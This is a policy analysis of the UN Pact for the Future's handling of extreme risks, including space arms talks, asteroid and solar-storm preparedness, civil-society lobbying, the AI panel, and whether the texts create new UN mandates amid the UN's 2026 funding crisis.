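In late 2021, a General Assembly committee voted 163 to 8 to set up a working group on responsible behaviour, with Russia and China opposed, according to Payload's *UN Committee Votes “Yes” on Space Norms Resolution*. That group ended in 2023 without an agreed report. A smaller group of government experts adopted a report on 16 August 2024, according to the UN General Assembly's *Weapons of mass destruction in outer space*. But the experts had only discussed what a binding agreement might contain, and governments had not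 started negotiating a treaty by the time of the summit.

The dispute continued after the Pact. Ten weeks after the summit, the UN General Assembly's *Further practical measures for the prevention of an arms race* (2024), a resolution in line with the Russian and Chinese approach, passed by 128 votes to 50, with 8 abstentions. Governments did agree to combine two competing sets of talks into one working group, which is due to run until 2028.

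The group's second year ended in Geneva with little progress, according to Newsroom America's *UN Space Arms Talks Stall as Military Space Race Accelerates* (2026). Jessica West of Project Ploughshares thought the rival governments seemed to be living in two different worlds.

Their statements at the General Assembly that autumn support this view. On 21 October, China's disarmament ambassador, Li Chijiang, said the United States had openly admitted deploying weapons in orbit (Xinhua's *中国裁军大使呼吁防止外空军备竞赛和武器化* (2026)). He argued that voluntary rules could not stop the weaponization of space, and that a war there could not be won and must not be fought. His line about war adapts the Reagan-Gorbachev sentence that governments quote in Action 25. Russia called for legal commitments not to place weapons in space, according to RIA Novosti's *Россия предлагает ООН принять обязательства о неразмещении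 оружия в космосе* (2026). Earlier that month, Russia and Belarus had criticized Golden Dome, an American missile defence project that would include interceptors in orbit (Vesti's *Россия и Белоруссия выступают против милитаризации в космосе*).

On 5 December, the American commander Admiral Samuel Paparo said that China had used a weapon from space for the first time and had tried to hide it. The US Air Force secretary confirmed that the United States had also tested weapons in space, according to Arete News' *U.S. and Chinese space weapons tests raise arms control stakes* (2026). If the weapons were conventional, neither country broke Article IV. Nor did they clearly break Action 27(a), in which governments promised to pursue negotiations but not to stop testing.

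### The committee on peaceful uses in 2026

Governments assigned the work in Action 56(a) to the Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, which dates from 1958 and meets in Vienna. In 2007 it adopted voluntary guidelines on limiting debris, and in 2019 it adopted others on space safety more broadly. The committee now has 110 members and takes every decision by consensus, so any member can block a proposal. Consensus makes the main space powers more likely to accept the result, but *COPUOS at a turning point* (Martinez, 2026) observes that members have to weaken proposals to get everyone's agreement.

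The committee ended its June 2026 meeting without adopting a report, and therefore without an agreed agenda for 2027. Martinez reports that a working group on the long-term sustainability of space activities could not settle its work plan. An expert group on tracking objects in space could not agree on its recommendations about two of the 2019 guidelines, which cover sharing operators' contact details and checking for possible collisions. The members had already accepted both guidelines and disagreed only about how to apply them.

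The United Nations transcript *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, 69th session, 858th meeting* (2026) shows how slow this process can be. As delegates went through the draft report paragraph by paragraph, the United States objected to the word "noted" because it implied an action by the committee. Russia rejected a Ukrainian sentence about a training centre hosted by Russia's space agency. The chair reminded them that they had to finish by seven that evening because the UN was short of cash.

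Sharing contact details can help satellite operators prevent collisions. In September 2019, ESA moved its Aeolus satellite to avoid a SpaceX satellite after the estimated chance of a collision rose to about one in 1,000, ten times ESA's threshold for moving. No rule determined which satellite should move. SpaceX later said that a fault in its paging system had kept its staff from seeing the latest messages.

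The Secure World Foundation, a research group that observes the committee, has therefore proposed a "telephone book" of satellite operators. This is probably the most achievable reform, since it does not require anyone to reveal military secrets or accept a new treaty. In a statement that June, the Secure World Foundation (2026) added that data that changes often may need a faster system than data that rarely changes.

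Governments have held the discussions they promised in Action 56. In October 2024 UNOOSA brought officials and companies together in New York, where they agreed that traffic coordination needed urgent attention. The committee's legal subcommittee took up debris and traffic again in 2026, according to Intersputnik, an intergovernmental satellite organisation. But there is still no new framework, and UNOOSA is struggling even to keep the UN's register of space objects up to date, Martinez reports.

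### UNISPACE IV

The proposed UNISPACE IV conference in Vienna would mark the Outer Space Treaty's sixtieth anniversary in 2027. Italy and Morocco led the early consultations, according to UNOOSA's *UNISPACE IV* (2025). In the United Nations' *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, 69th session* debate, Switzerland said it wants the conference to show that the committee can offer concrete solutions on traffic, debris and resources.

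In June 2026, most of the committee seemed to support holding the conference, but there was no consensus. Austria offered a large contribution, but funding would still fall short. China supported the plan but insisted that the documents give priority to "developing countries", a term the United States had rejected earlier in the year. The chair proposed to settle the matter later through a silence procedure and take the outcome to the General Assembly that autumn. As of early December 2026, no decision to hold the conference appears to be public, which leaves little time to prepare one for 2027.

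A conference can lead to useful institutions, though slowly. The 1999 UNISPACE III conference started the work that led to the UN-backed asteroid warning system about fifteen years later.

### Asteroids and solar storms

Governments left asteroids and solar storms out of both actions, but other organisations already work on them. The International Asteroid Warning Network connects observatories and issues a warning if an object more than ten metres wide has at least a one per cent chance of hitting Earth. The Space Mission Planning Advisory Group brings space agencies together to plan how they might deflect an asteroid.

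The network issued its first such warning in January 2025, four months after the summit, about an asteroid called 2024 YR4. Estimates of the chance that it would hit Earth in 2032 rose to about 3 per cent before further observations effectively ruled out an impact. The system worked, but neither group can order a deflection, and governments have not agreed on who would decide. With little warning, a nuclear device might be the only option, and using one could conflict with existing treaties.

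Responsibility for handling solar storms is more scattered. National forecasting centres share warnings through the International Space Environment Service, the World Meteorological Organization coordinates observations, and the UN's aviation agency has a system for alerting airlines. Forecasters can often see an eruption on the Sun a day or more before it reaches Earth, but they usually learn how damaging it will be less than an hour ahead, when it passes spacecraft about 1.5 million kilometres from Earth.

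A strong geomagnetic storm can increase the risk of collisions in orbit because it heats and expands the upper atmosphere, which drags satellites off their predicted paths. In May 2024, while governments were negotiating the Pact, the strongest storm in about twenty years forced thousands of satellites to adjust their orbits. It also disrupted the navigation systems that American farmers were using to plant crops.

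In the 2024 risk survey, respondents gave multilateral institutions their lowest preparedness score for space-based events. That seems too harsh for asteroids, but reasonable for a solar storm so severe that it might count as a complex global shock. Forecasters could warn of such a storm, but no international body is responsible for coordinating repairs if power grids and satellites failed in many countries at once.

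## What civil-society groups asked for on extreme risks

Think tanks, foundations and campaigners spent three years trying to influence how the Pact for the Future addressed extreme risks. Few of them worked on such risks full time, and most came from related fields such as foresight, nuclear disarmament or UN reform.

### The groups and their money

The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, a Geneva think tank founded in 2021, had the most detailed plan. In the *SI OCA Plan* (2022), the institute's staff counted 69 proposals in *Our Common Agenda* and judged 15 relevant to long-term governance. They wanted the Declaration on Future Generations to cover global catastrophic and existential risks, the Global Digital Compact to address the safety of very advanced AI, and the Global Risk Report to represent the worst risks accurately. They also feared that governments would dilute or politicize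 the UN's new language on existential risk.

The Simon Institute received about 144,000 Swiss francs in its first year. It also signed an agreement with the Swiss government, a UN member state, for a 50,000-franc grant to study how to govern existential risk. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, later recommended a grant of $1,461,194 over two years from its programme on advanced AI. Digital Watch's *Simon Institute for Longterm Governance* now describes the institute's main work as diplomacy on the most capable AI systems.

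The School of International Futures, a British non-profit that teaches foresight, took a broader approach. With the group Foundations for Tomorrow, it launched a pledge at the Dubai Futures Forum in November 2023 that attracted about 100 signatories. School of International Futures' *The Pledge Network* lists four main demands:

- a declaration on the rights of future generations
- a well-resourced UN Special Envoy to represent them
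- substantive commitments to "futures-oriented governance"
- obligations to make fairness between generations part of how institutions work

Existential risk appears only once in the pledge's recommendations, at the end of a list of related themes. In its written input to the Pact, the School of International Futures made requests about the opening and the chapter on youth and future generations. It left the form blank for the chapters that would cover nuclear weapons, AI and global shocks.

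The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, runs the Global Governance Innovation Network, which also sent an input. Stimson published the memo in which Hoffman argued for emergency platforms. The Global Challenges Foundation, set up by the Swedish investor László Szombatfalvy, worked partly by funding others. It paid for Stimson's *Governing AI for the Future of Humanity* (2025), published after the summit, which proposed a global network for AI foresight.

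The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, received a cryptocurrency gift worth several hundred million dollars in 2021 from Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of Ethereum. It concentrated on the Compact, with its *Submission to the Global Digital Compact* (2023) and a separate consultation of 25 AI organisations, including Google DeepMind and the Ada Lovelace Institute. In an open letter before the summit, the Institute and The Elders, a group of former leaders, called on governments to start building global governance of AI and said that no country could tackle the biggest risks alone.

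Academic risk centres mostly worked through individual researchers. The best known were the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge and the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which closed in April 2024. Toby Ord, then at the Oxford institute, wrote the policy brief *Toward a Declaration on Future Generations* with three others (Hale, Moorhouse and colleagues, 2023). Several of the groups most focused on existential risk depended on a small circle of technology donors. Open Philanthropy, for example, had given the Oxford institute more than $14 million by the end of 2021.

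Nuclear disarmament groups had a longer history at the UN. Those that sent inputs included the Canadian Network to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, Hiroshima Prefecture's peace organisation and the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN). ICAN, which won the 2017 Nobel Peace Prize for its work on the treaty banning nuclear weapons, wants every state to join it.

### How they could reach negotiators

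Written input was the most open channel for outside groups, but also the easiest for negotiators to ignore. Germany and Namibia, which led the talks on the Pact, consulted outside groups on 13 December 2023 and accepted written inputs until the end of that month. They published the zero draft less than four weeks later. By then they had received inputs from 80 states and groups of states and more than 500 from other contributors, according to Global Policy Watch's *2024 Summit of the Future* (2024).

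The list of submitters in the United Nations' *Pact for the Future Zero Draft* includes Amnesty International, Microsoft and an animal shelter in California. It does not include the Future of Life Institute, the Global Challenges Foundation or the Cambridge centre. The Declaration had its own round of inputs, and the United Nations' *Compilation of Stakeholders’ written inputs for the Declaration on Future Generations* includes inputs from the Pledge Network and Oxford University's Future of Climate Cooperation project.

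After the zero drafts, groups outside government had to work mainly through states. School of International Futures' *Achieving high ambition commitments to Future Generations* (2024) gave supporters a template letter to their foreign ministry, with proposed wording. They had to send it before 17 April because delegations' comments on the Declaration were due on 19 April. Wales hosted a meeting for interested governments and experts on 30 April.

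At the UN's civil society conference in Nairobi on 9 and 10 May, participants launched coalitions on particular themes. The next draft of the Pact is dated 14 May, so the coalitions had almost no chance of changing it and could only try to influence later drafts.

Private meetings offered better access. The Millennium Project's *Summary of Child Youth and Futures Focused Organizations* (February 2024) set out plans for expert panels and briefings for diplomats. In November 2021, the Simon Institute had organised a dinner for senior delegates and biosecurity researchers during a meeting on the Biological Weapons Convention. It cost $6,000 to $7,000, including staff time, and one grant-maker valued it at about $50,000.

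The United Nations Foundation, a charity created with a $1 billion gift from the media owner Ted Turner, had the closest access to the negotiations. Its *Summit of the Future Highlights* reports that it helped at least 20 governments with the negotiations and directly assisted six co-facilitators, the diplomats who led the talks. It also brought more than 100 ambassadors together for informal conversations. These conversations were about gender equality, digital change and climate resilience, so the foundation was not using its access mainly to promote work on extreme risks.

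### Requests and results

Many of the specific requests come from a joint submission led by Future of Climate Cooperation. People from the Simon Institute, Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government and several other organisations endorsed it. On AI, a working group of the World Federalist Movement asked governments to establish a global framework urgently and to set out in the Pact how they would do it. The table compares these and other requests with the adopted text.

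| Request | Who wanted it | Adopted text | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Define future generations as people not yet born | Future of Climate Cooperation | The Declaration describes them as generations "that do not yet exist" | Met |
| Protect the UN's language on existential risk from dilution | Simon Institute | A general warning in the Pact's opening and one about nuclear war, with no definition | Partly met |
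| Cover catastrophic and existential risks in the Declaration | Simon Institute | Paragraph 27 covers "future global shocks" but not existential risk | Partly met |
| Give the UN well-resourced foresight capacity | Future of Climate Cooperation, School of International Futures | Action 33(a) and paragraph 31 promise more capacity but attach no money | Partly met |
| Assess whether policies are fair to future generations | School of International Futures | Paragraph 26 promises forward-looking impact assessments, but nobody has to check them | Partly met |
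| Create a Forum for Future Generations | Future of Climate Cooperation | Paragraph 32(b) provides for one high-level meeting | Partly met |
| Set out a process for a global framework on AI | World Federalist Movement | The Compact provides for a scientific panel and a dialogue | Partly met |
| Publish regular UN reports on global risks | Simon Institute | No such provision; Guterres publishes them on his own authority | Absent |
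| Publish a report on future generations every five years | Future of Climate Cooperation | One report, for 2028, on how governments have carried out the Declaration | Absent |
| Appoint a Special Envoy for Future Generations | Future of Climate Cooperation, School of International Futures | Governments only "take note" of the proposal | Absent |
| Set up emergency platforms and review their performance | Hoffman | The Secretary-General is to "consider approaches" to global shocks | Absent |
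| Get every state to join the treaty banning nuclear weapons | ICAN | Action 25 does not mention the treaty | Absent |

Governments fully met only one request, and it required nothing of them. They were willing to describe future generations and endorse foresight, but they mostly avoided commitments that would have created a new post, a regular report or a procedure for emergencies. The main exception is the AI panel, whose supporters included many governments that wanted a say in a technology developed elsewhere.

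The groups also asked for less on extreme risks than their private plans suggest. The joint submission never uses the word "existential". It refers to unforeseen "global shocks" and lists new technologies as one source of risk, but does not name pandemics or nuclear war. Neither the joint submission nor the School's input contains a request for governments to define existential risk, although Guterres had called in 2021 for work on a definition.

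This was probably deliberate, at least for the Simon Institute. Its staff had found that talk of existential risk put off officials who wanted to focus on progress, and that many associated the proposed solutions with utopian views of technology, so they decided to adapt their language to each audience. Future generations and foresight were easier to promote, but a government could accept both without doing anything about engineered pathogens. The Declaration is therefore vague because of how some supporters presented the issue as well as what governments refused.

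### Evidence of influence

If the Pact includes something a group asked for, that is weak evidence that the request had any effect. Guterres had already proposed the Special Envoy, the Futures Lab, the risk report and the Emergency Platform in 2021, and many groups later asked for things on his list. Mindplex's *The United Nations and our uncertain future* reports that experts in a Millennium Project survey strongly supported five of the UN's foresight proposals and rated the Futures Lab the most critical. Governments did not name the Lab in the Pact despite this support.

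The most credible claim of influence concerns *Our Common Agenda*, which came two years before the Pact negotiations began. According to the Simon Institute, Ord and staff from the Cambridge centre and the Future of Life Institute helped get the concept of existential risk into the report through personal contacts in Guterres's office. The institute was writing for potential donors, who had an interest in hearing that such contacts worked. But it gives most of the credit to other people, and *In short, longtermism has arrived* (Lynch 2022) independently reports that Ord had advised the UN on its strategy for the future.

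Guterres had already called climate change an existential threat in 2018. In 2021 he introduced a general category of extreme, catastrophic and existential risks that the UN should identify. Ord and other researchers organise the subject in much the same way, so their influence is likely.

The phrase could then have reached the Pact without further lobbying, because it was already in the zero draft. The drafters could have taken it from *Our Common Agenda*. The written inputs came early enough to help, but those from the Simon Institute's partners and the School gave the drafters little reason to add it.

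The definition of future generations is a closer match. The joint submission quoted the Maastricht Principles, a 2023 statement by human-rights experts, which refer to generations that "do not yet exist" but will, and "who will inherit the Earth". The Declaration uses almost the same wording. Two fellows of the United Nations Foundation endorsed the submission, and the foundation was advising the diplomats who led the talks, so the wording could plausibly have come from the submission. But the principles were public, and a government or UN staff could have suggested the wording instead. Only testimony from the Jamaican and Dutch negotiators or their staff could establish where it came from.

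The proposal for a Special Envoy is better evidence because the dated drafts show the groups losing. The Declaration's zero draft of 26 March 2024 encouraged the Secretary-General to appoint one. The School of International Futures gave that wording one of its highest ratings, but warned that nobody seemed ready to fund the post. By September, governments were only taking note of the proposal. It was one of the network's four main demands and had the support of national lobbying, template letters and sympathetic governments. Supporters were still making the case after the summit, in the School of International Futures' *A UN Champion for Future Generations Cannot Wait*.

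Stimson had long supported UN reform, but it had even less time to defend emergency platforms. It published Hoffman's memo on 5 September, eight days before the draft that dropped them, and the memo came too late to matter.

The Transnational Institute, a left-leaning research group in Amsterdam that opposes corporate influence, makes a rival claim. In *Building a global movement*, it takes some credit for keeping "multistakeholderism", by which it means arrangements that give companies a seat alongside governments, out of the Pact. The institute had held policy dialogues with delegates from the Group of 77. The drafts partly fit this account, since governments removed the call for a "multistakeholder" response to global shocks. However, "multi-stakeholder" remains in the Compact, and some governments already disliked the term, so the institute may only have strengthened their objections.

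Researchers had a clearer effect on UN documents that governments did not negotiate. In 2022, the Simon Institute planned to write a paper on existential risk and technology for a review of the Sendai Framework on disasters. The UN's disaster-reduction office (UNDRR) published a study on that subject, *Existential risk and rapid technological change*, which covers biotechnology and AI. In February 2024, a UN University paper, *‘Human Proof’ Our Global Governance System* (Day, 2024), quoted Ord's estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe. Day had been the Simon Institute's main contact for its work with a UN advisory board.

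The institute had less success influencing the method of the Global Risk Report, even though it planned to work directly with the official in charge. Respondents to the report's questionnaire still could not rate extinction above much smaller disasters.

### The dispute over development

Many developing countries doubted that the UN should be discussing distant catastrophes. Lynch reports that some low- and middle-income countries suspected *Our Common Agenda* of repackaging existing programmes and saw it as a distraction from getting rich countries to pay more for climate action and the UN's development goals. Gowan writes in *The Summit of Fearful Odds?* that the Group of 77 insisted on moving the summit from 2023 to 2024 so that it would not compete with a summit on the development goals. In December 2023 an Arab diplomat said that the interests of future generations felt too abstract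 while children in Gaza and Ukraine risked death every day.

Longtermism, the view that improving the very long-term future is a key moral priority, drew suspicion partly because of its donors. It had close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that uses data to decide where to give. One of that movement's largest backers, Sam Bankman-Fried, faced fraud charges by December 2022 after his cryptocurrency exchange collapsed. UN officials told Lynch that they wanted to keep their distance. They pointed out that the UN Charter of 1945 already promised to save "succeeding generations" from war, and that the Futures Lab's horizon was five to ten years, not thousands.

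This reply protects the UN's reputation but gives up much of the researchers' argument. Someone who plans only ten years ahead has good reason to prepare for another pandemic, but little reason to treat a small chance of extinction as far worse than a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity, because the difference between the two lies mostly in the later generations who would never exist.

The School of International Futures argued that foresight would speed up progress on the development goals. COVID-19 supports a version of this argument, that preparing for shocks can protect development, since the pandemic closed schools and strained public finances in countries that had done nothing to cause it. But the argument is strongest for pandemics and food crises, which harm poor people now, and much weaker for risks that matter mainly because of their effects on the distant future.

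Work on extreme risks competed with the development goals more for diplomats' attention than for money. Guterres requested a few million dollars to start carrying out the Pact, while the UN puts the shortfall in funding for the development goals at about $4 trillion a year. Cancelling all the work on extreme risks would have made no visible difference to that gap. Gowan describes diplomats from small missions who lacked the time and background to study AI or outer space in detail. UN officials replied that the world could not wait for diplomats to do their homework. They were right, but small missions still lacked the staff to do it. Briefings from outside groups could help, although they also gave those groups more influence over delegations with few experts of their own.

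Advocates of development largely won in the Pact's text. Governments put sustainable development first among the five chapters and called poverty the greatest global challenge. According to Gowan, most members of the Group of 77 were pragmatic about finance and accepted extensive wording on their concerns in the hope that the World Bank and the IMF would act on it. They too received mostly promises. Gowan notes that crises such as Suez in 1956 have usually changed the UN more than summits have. If that pattern holds, the civil-society groups' unused proposals may matter most after the next global shock.

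## Whether the texts give the UN a new mandate on extreme risks

Governments rejected most of the posts, reports and procedures that civil-society groups wanted, but they did ask the UN to do several things about extreme risks. Guterres treats the Pact as a source of new work. In the United Nations' *Mandate implementation review* (2025), a report on how governments create and review the UN's tasks, he lists it with the development goals among the major initiatives that member states have entrusted to the organisation. Russia's deputy foreign minister had dismissed the Pact as a vague declaration.

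### What counts as a mandate

Guterres's report defines a mandate as "a request or directive for action" by the UN Secretariat or another body that carries out UN work. The request or directive must appear in the UN Charter or in a resolution or decision of a UN intergovernmental organ. Diplomats also use the word for the whole document that contains such requests. The Pact is a mandate in that looser sense, because it is a General Assembly resolution that contains requests. The narrower sense is more useful here because it separates instructions to the UN from governments' promises about their own conduct.

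Most of the Pact consists of promises by governments. The United Nations assigns 261 of the 363 commitments in the three texts to member states, leaving 102, or 28 per cent, to the UN system and others. When governments promise to honour their existing assurances on nuclear weapons, for example, UN staff have nothing to carry out.

The definition is broad enough to cover both a request for a short report and a request to run a peacekeeping force. In March 2026 governments agreed on a higher standard for future mandates in the UN General Assembly's *Mandate creation, implementation and review for an efficient and effective United Nations* (2026), which calls for clear objectives and activities, timelines, review clauses and, where appropriate, funding arrangements. Although the resolution came after the Pact, it suggests four questions to ask about each provision. The dispute over the Emergency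 Platform suggests a fifth, about powers.

- **Task:** does the provision ask a UN body to do something it was not already doing?
- **Power:** does it let that body do something it had no authority to do before?
- **Money:** did governments provide funds for the work?
- **Deadline:** is there a date for a result?
- **Review:** will anyone compare the result with a stated aim, so that a failure would show?

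In UN usage, a new task is enough to make a new mandate. The other four tests indicate how much to expect from a mandate, and few Assembly mandates would pass all four. Guterres's report found that more than 85 per cent of active mandates contain no instructions on review or termination. In 2024, more than 15 per cent of Assembly resolutions called for new activities "within existing resources", a phrase more than four times as common as in 2000.

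### The provisions against the five tests

| Provision | New task for the UN | New power | New money | Deadline | Review that can find failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global shocks: Action 54(a) | Yes, to consider approaches | No | None | None | No aim to measure against |
| Foresight: Action 33(a) | More of an existing task | No | A small sum requested | None | No measure of success |
| Future generations: Declaration, paragraph 32 | Yes, a report and a meeting | No | Not specified | 83rd session | Yes, but without agreed measures |
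| Nuclear war: Action 25 | No | No | None | None | No |
| Biological risks: Action 26(b) to (e) | No | No | None | None | No |
| Civilian AI: Compact, objective 5 | Yes, a panel and a dialogue | No, advice only | Cost unknown at adoption | Only for starting talks on the details | Yes, against the Compact's objectives |
| Military AI and autonomous weapons: Action 27(b), (d) and (e) | No, existing work continues | No | None | None | No |
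| Space: Actions 27(a) and 56 | Talks on new frameworks in an existing committee | No | None | None | No |

None of the provisions gives the UN a new power. The Compact's section on AI does best on the tests, and the nuclear and biological provisions fail all of them because they are promises by governments.

Action 54(a) sets a new task but little else, although governments were more specific elsewhere. In Action 55(e) of the Pact, they gave the Secretary-General until the end of the seventy-ninth session to recommend how the UN should work with local authorities. In the Compact, they asked him to propose an office for digital technology and to set out its functions, structure, staffing, resources and the renewal of its mandate. They could have asked for the same details on global shocks.

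### The argument that the mandate is new

Someone who thinks the summit gave the UN a new mandate on extreme risks can argue as follows:

1. The Assembly addressed new requests to the Secretary-General, and such requests are mandates.
2. Governments agreed on the first common definition of a complex global shock.
3. They created new UN bodies on AI.
4. Together, these steps give the UN a responsibility for extreme risks that it did not have before.

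The claim about requests is true, but it covers very little. Action 54(a) and the report on future generations are new tasks, while the requests on foresight and on technology and security extend work already under way. Action 54(a) has produced an internal task team and a short paper, both of which Guterres could have ordered without being asked.

The definition of a global shock also appears to be new, but it does not require anyone to act, and Guterres convened his crisis group in 2022 without one. The definition is mainly useful because member states could use it in a later resolution without reopening the argument over what a shock is.

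The AI bodies are much stronger evidence of a new mandate. Before the summit, the UN had no permanent scientific panel on AI chosen by its member states. The panel created since then has warned of catastrophic outcomes, but its mandate is limited to non-military AI, and extreme risk is only one of its subjects.

The conclusion does not follow even if all three claims are true. A mandate on extreme risks would have to connect nuclear war, engineered pathogens, AI and the hazards the Pact leaves out, such as very large volcanic eruptions. The AI panel has no reason to study eruptions, and Action 54(a) is about responding to shocks, so neither gives anyone the task of preventing the worst shocks.

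### The argument that the texts restate old commitments

The opposite case has a similar structure:

1. In the main clause on global shocks, governments limit the Secretary-General to "existing authorities".
2. Much of the text on disarmament repeats earlier commitments.
3. No UN body is responsible for extreme risk as a whole.
4. The UN's responsibilities are therefore the same as before.

Action 54(a) rules out new powers, but it can still give the Secretary-General a new task. The Secretariat cites nearly 4,000 texts as the basis for its work, and few of them can have changed its legal authority. The clause is therefore a new mandate, though a weak one.

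The Pact does repeat earlier texts on nuclear weapons, the Biological Weapons Convention and an arms race in space, which is normal at the UN. Guterres writes in his report that, since 2010, more than half of the Assembly's resolutions on recurring subjects have been very similar to earlier versions, and that small changes in wording can have significant practical effects. In the Pact, several of the small changes weakened the older text. For example, governments replaced halting and reversing an arms race with avoiding one. Stronger wording would have bound governments more tightly, but it would have given the UN a mandate only if it also gave some UN body work to do.

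The claim that nobody is responsible for extreme risk as a whole is the strongest of the three. The UN has set up six working groups and two task teams to follow up on the Pact. Their themes are peace and security, financial reform, the development goals, digital technology, UN governance, youth, future generations and measures of progress beyond gross domestic product. An engineered pandemic could concern at least three of these groups without being the main focus of any.

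Nuclear inspectors and epidemiologists need different skills, and one body could not replace them. But somebody still has to compare the risks and notice which ones nobody is working on. The Global Risk Report does a little of this, but Guterres publishes it on his own authority, so his successor could stop publishing it.

The argument that the texts only restate what already existed is therefore right, with minor exceptions, about nuclear weapons, biological risks, military AI and space. It is wrong about civilian AI, where governments created something new, and narrowly wrong about global shocks. The UN gained one substantial mandate and a few small tasks, but nothing that covers extreme risks as a class.

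### How agreed words can become mandates

A middle view is that the Pact's wording may support mandates that governments have yet to write. Guterres makes a general case for this in his report, pointing out that repeated discussion can help establish norms and build consensus for future action.

The best-known precedent is the responsibility to protect. At the 2005 World Summit, leaders accepted that every state must protect its people from genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity. They also said they were ready to act through the Security Council if a state manifestly failed to do so. The text created no new body, and the Council could already authorize force. But the Council reaffirmed the principle in 2006, and Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon appointed a special adviser on it in 2008. In a March 2011 resolution, the Council restated the Libyan authorities' responsibility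 to protect their population and authorized force to protect civilians in Libya.

The Libyan case also shows how quickly such support can disappear. Russia and China believed the NATO-led air campaign went beyond what the Council had approved by helping rebels overthrow Muammar Gaddafi. In October 2011 they vetoed a resolution on Syria, the first of several vetoes on that conflict.

Leaders at the same summit also asked for a review of all UN mandates more than five years old. The review began in 2006. Guterres concedes in his report that it did not produce the intended results and that the problems it identified have since worsened.

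The difference may be partly due to how specific the wording was. On the responsibility to protect, leaders named four crimes and one body that could act. In Action 54, they defined a global shock but didn't say who could declare one, and they neither defined "existential risk" nor made any body responsible for it. Governments were more specific about AI in the Compact, where they asked the President of the General Assembly to appoint two diplomats to lead talks on how the panel and dialogue would work. Eleven months after the summit, the Assembly had approved the terms for both.

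This seems to have affected what gets attention. In January 2026 Guterres presented his priorities for the year to the Assembly. The SDG Knowledge Hub summary of his speech includes the AI panel, the AI dialogue and the expert group on alternatives to gross domestic product, but not the response to global shocks.

The 2026 resolution on mandates repeats some of the Pact's language. In it, governments agreed that all UN mandates should take into account "the needs and interests of future generations", a phrase that recurs throughout the Declaration. The phrase is easy to include, but anyone proposing a mandate on extreme risks could now quote it.

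### The cash shortage

A task also needs staff, and the UN has been short of money ever since the summit. In a letter to ambassadors on 28 January 2026, Guterres warned of "imminent financial collapse" (CTV News, *Guterres warns of UN's imminent financial collapse*). Unpaid contributions stood at $2.8 billion, according to figures presented to the Assembly's budget committee that year. A chart shown at the meeting listed debts of $2.04 billion for the United States, $429 million for China and $152 million for Japan, according to the United Nations record.

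An old accounting rule made the shortage worse. Suppose governments approved a budget of $100 but paid only $80, and the UN spent the $80. The rule treated the other $20 as unspent, so the UN had to credit it to member states, including those that had not paid, even though it had never received the money.

On 30 June 2026 the Assembly changed the rule for a four-year trial, under which the UN returns only money it has. Without the change, the UN would have had to return $420 million from its regular budget in January 2027. Xinhua's *UN reform of budget rule is not a fix* (2026) quotes the UN controller, Chandramouli Ramanathan, comparing the decision to getting a damaged boat to the coast for repairs. He added that the regular budget would run out of cash by the end of August unless more contributions arrived. Human Rights Watch's *United Nations Funding Crisis and Human Rights* (2026) also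 found that severe problems remained.

Governments approved $2.9 million to start carrying out the Pact in 2025, less than 0.1 per cent of the UN's regular budget. They could easily have found more if they had wanted to, so the crisis does not fully explain the slow progress on global shocks.

Staff cuts may matter more. The UN abolished some 2,900 posts on 1 January 2026, according to *The UN Cut 2,900 Jobs* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus. In October, Guterres proposed cutting another $40.8 million from the 2027 budget, according to Global Issues' *‘Need for UN has never been greater,’ UN chief says* (2026). Action 54(a) has no deadline or budget, so a manager who has lost staff will probably postpone work on it.

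### What the UN80 review could do to the Pact

UN80, Guterres's reform programme, includes cuts and a review of the UN's existing mandates. The Secretary-General has until the end of December 2026 to identify mandates that are inactive, duplicative or fully implemented. A working group of governments is to finish its work on the review by 30 April 2027. Unless governments decide otherwise, a mandate stays valid until it is fully implemented or reaches its end date.

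Action 54(a) is vulnerable because it requires so little. Anyone who dislikes the subject could argue that the task is complete once the Secretary-General has considered some approaches and consulted governments. Others could say that it duplicates existing work, which was a common objection to the Emergency Platform.

The AI panel is safer from the review because governments exempted several kinds of mandate, including those that create institutions, and the resolution that established the panel clearly creates one. Mandates that set universal norms are also exempt. Supporters of the Pact could argue that the whole text sets such norms, but that argument would be harder to defend for a request to consider approaches.

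The Group of 77's *Ministerial Declaration* (2026) gives the Pact some further protection. Ministers supported the aims of UN80 but insisted that only the body that created a mandate should review it. For the Pact, that is the General Assembly, where the group's members hold a majority. They might not use that majority to defend work on extreme risks, since in the same declaration they again called poverty the greatest global challenge.

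### The United States and other doubters

The first doubters were the governments that supported Russia's late amendment, which the United Nations said included Iran, North Korea and Syria. Russia and North Korea also voted against the 2026 resolution on mandates, as did Belarus and Nicaragua, while 168 states voted for it (United Nations in India, 2026).

American opposition has mattered more since January 2025, when Donald Trump returned to office. In March 2025 an American diplomat told the General Assembly that the United States "rejects and denounces" the 2030 Agenda, the development plan that much of the Pact rests on. In January 2026 the United States announced that it would leave 66 international organisations, 31 of them UN bodies. It has also cut its voluntary funding and withheld mandatory payments. Ramanathan expected the country to owe about $1.8 billion at the end of 2026 if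 it paid nothing more.

The United States cannot veto an Assembly resolution, as the vote to appoint the AI panel showed. But the UN depends on US money, and the Pact's provisions on AI, nuclear weapons and space would require information and restraint, much of it from companies and armed forces under US jurisdiction. Russia's opposition matters less for the budget but just as much for nuclear weapons. The Assembly could therefore give the UN a stronger mandate over both countries' objections, but the UN would struggle to carry it out.

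### Independent assessments and the coming reviews

The most detailed outside assessment so far is the Stimson Center's *Global Governance Innovation Report 2026* (2026). It uses 452 indicators to measure progress on 40 of the Pact's 56 actions. Snyder and Yusuf, in *Turning the Pact for the Future into SDG Action*, give the results:

| Result | Share of indicators |
|---|---|
| Substantive progress | 29% |
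| Minimal progress | 27% |
| No progress | 30% |
| Regression | 14% |

Regression was more common in the chapters that contain most of the provisions on extreme risks, at 20 per cent for peace and security and 17 per cent for global governance.

These figures are weak evidence about extreme risks. Many of the indicators come from the development goals and measure conditions in the world, such as conflict deaths per 100,000 people. That number can fall for reasons unrelated to the Pact, and it would not reflect the danger of a nuclear war until one began. Stimson also advocates for the Pact, although its finding that 44 per cent of indicators show no progress or regression is unfavourable.

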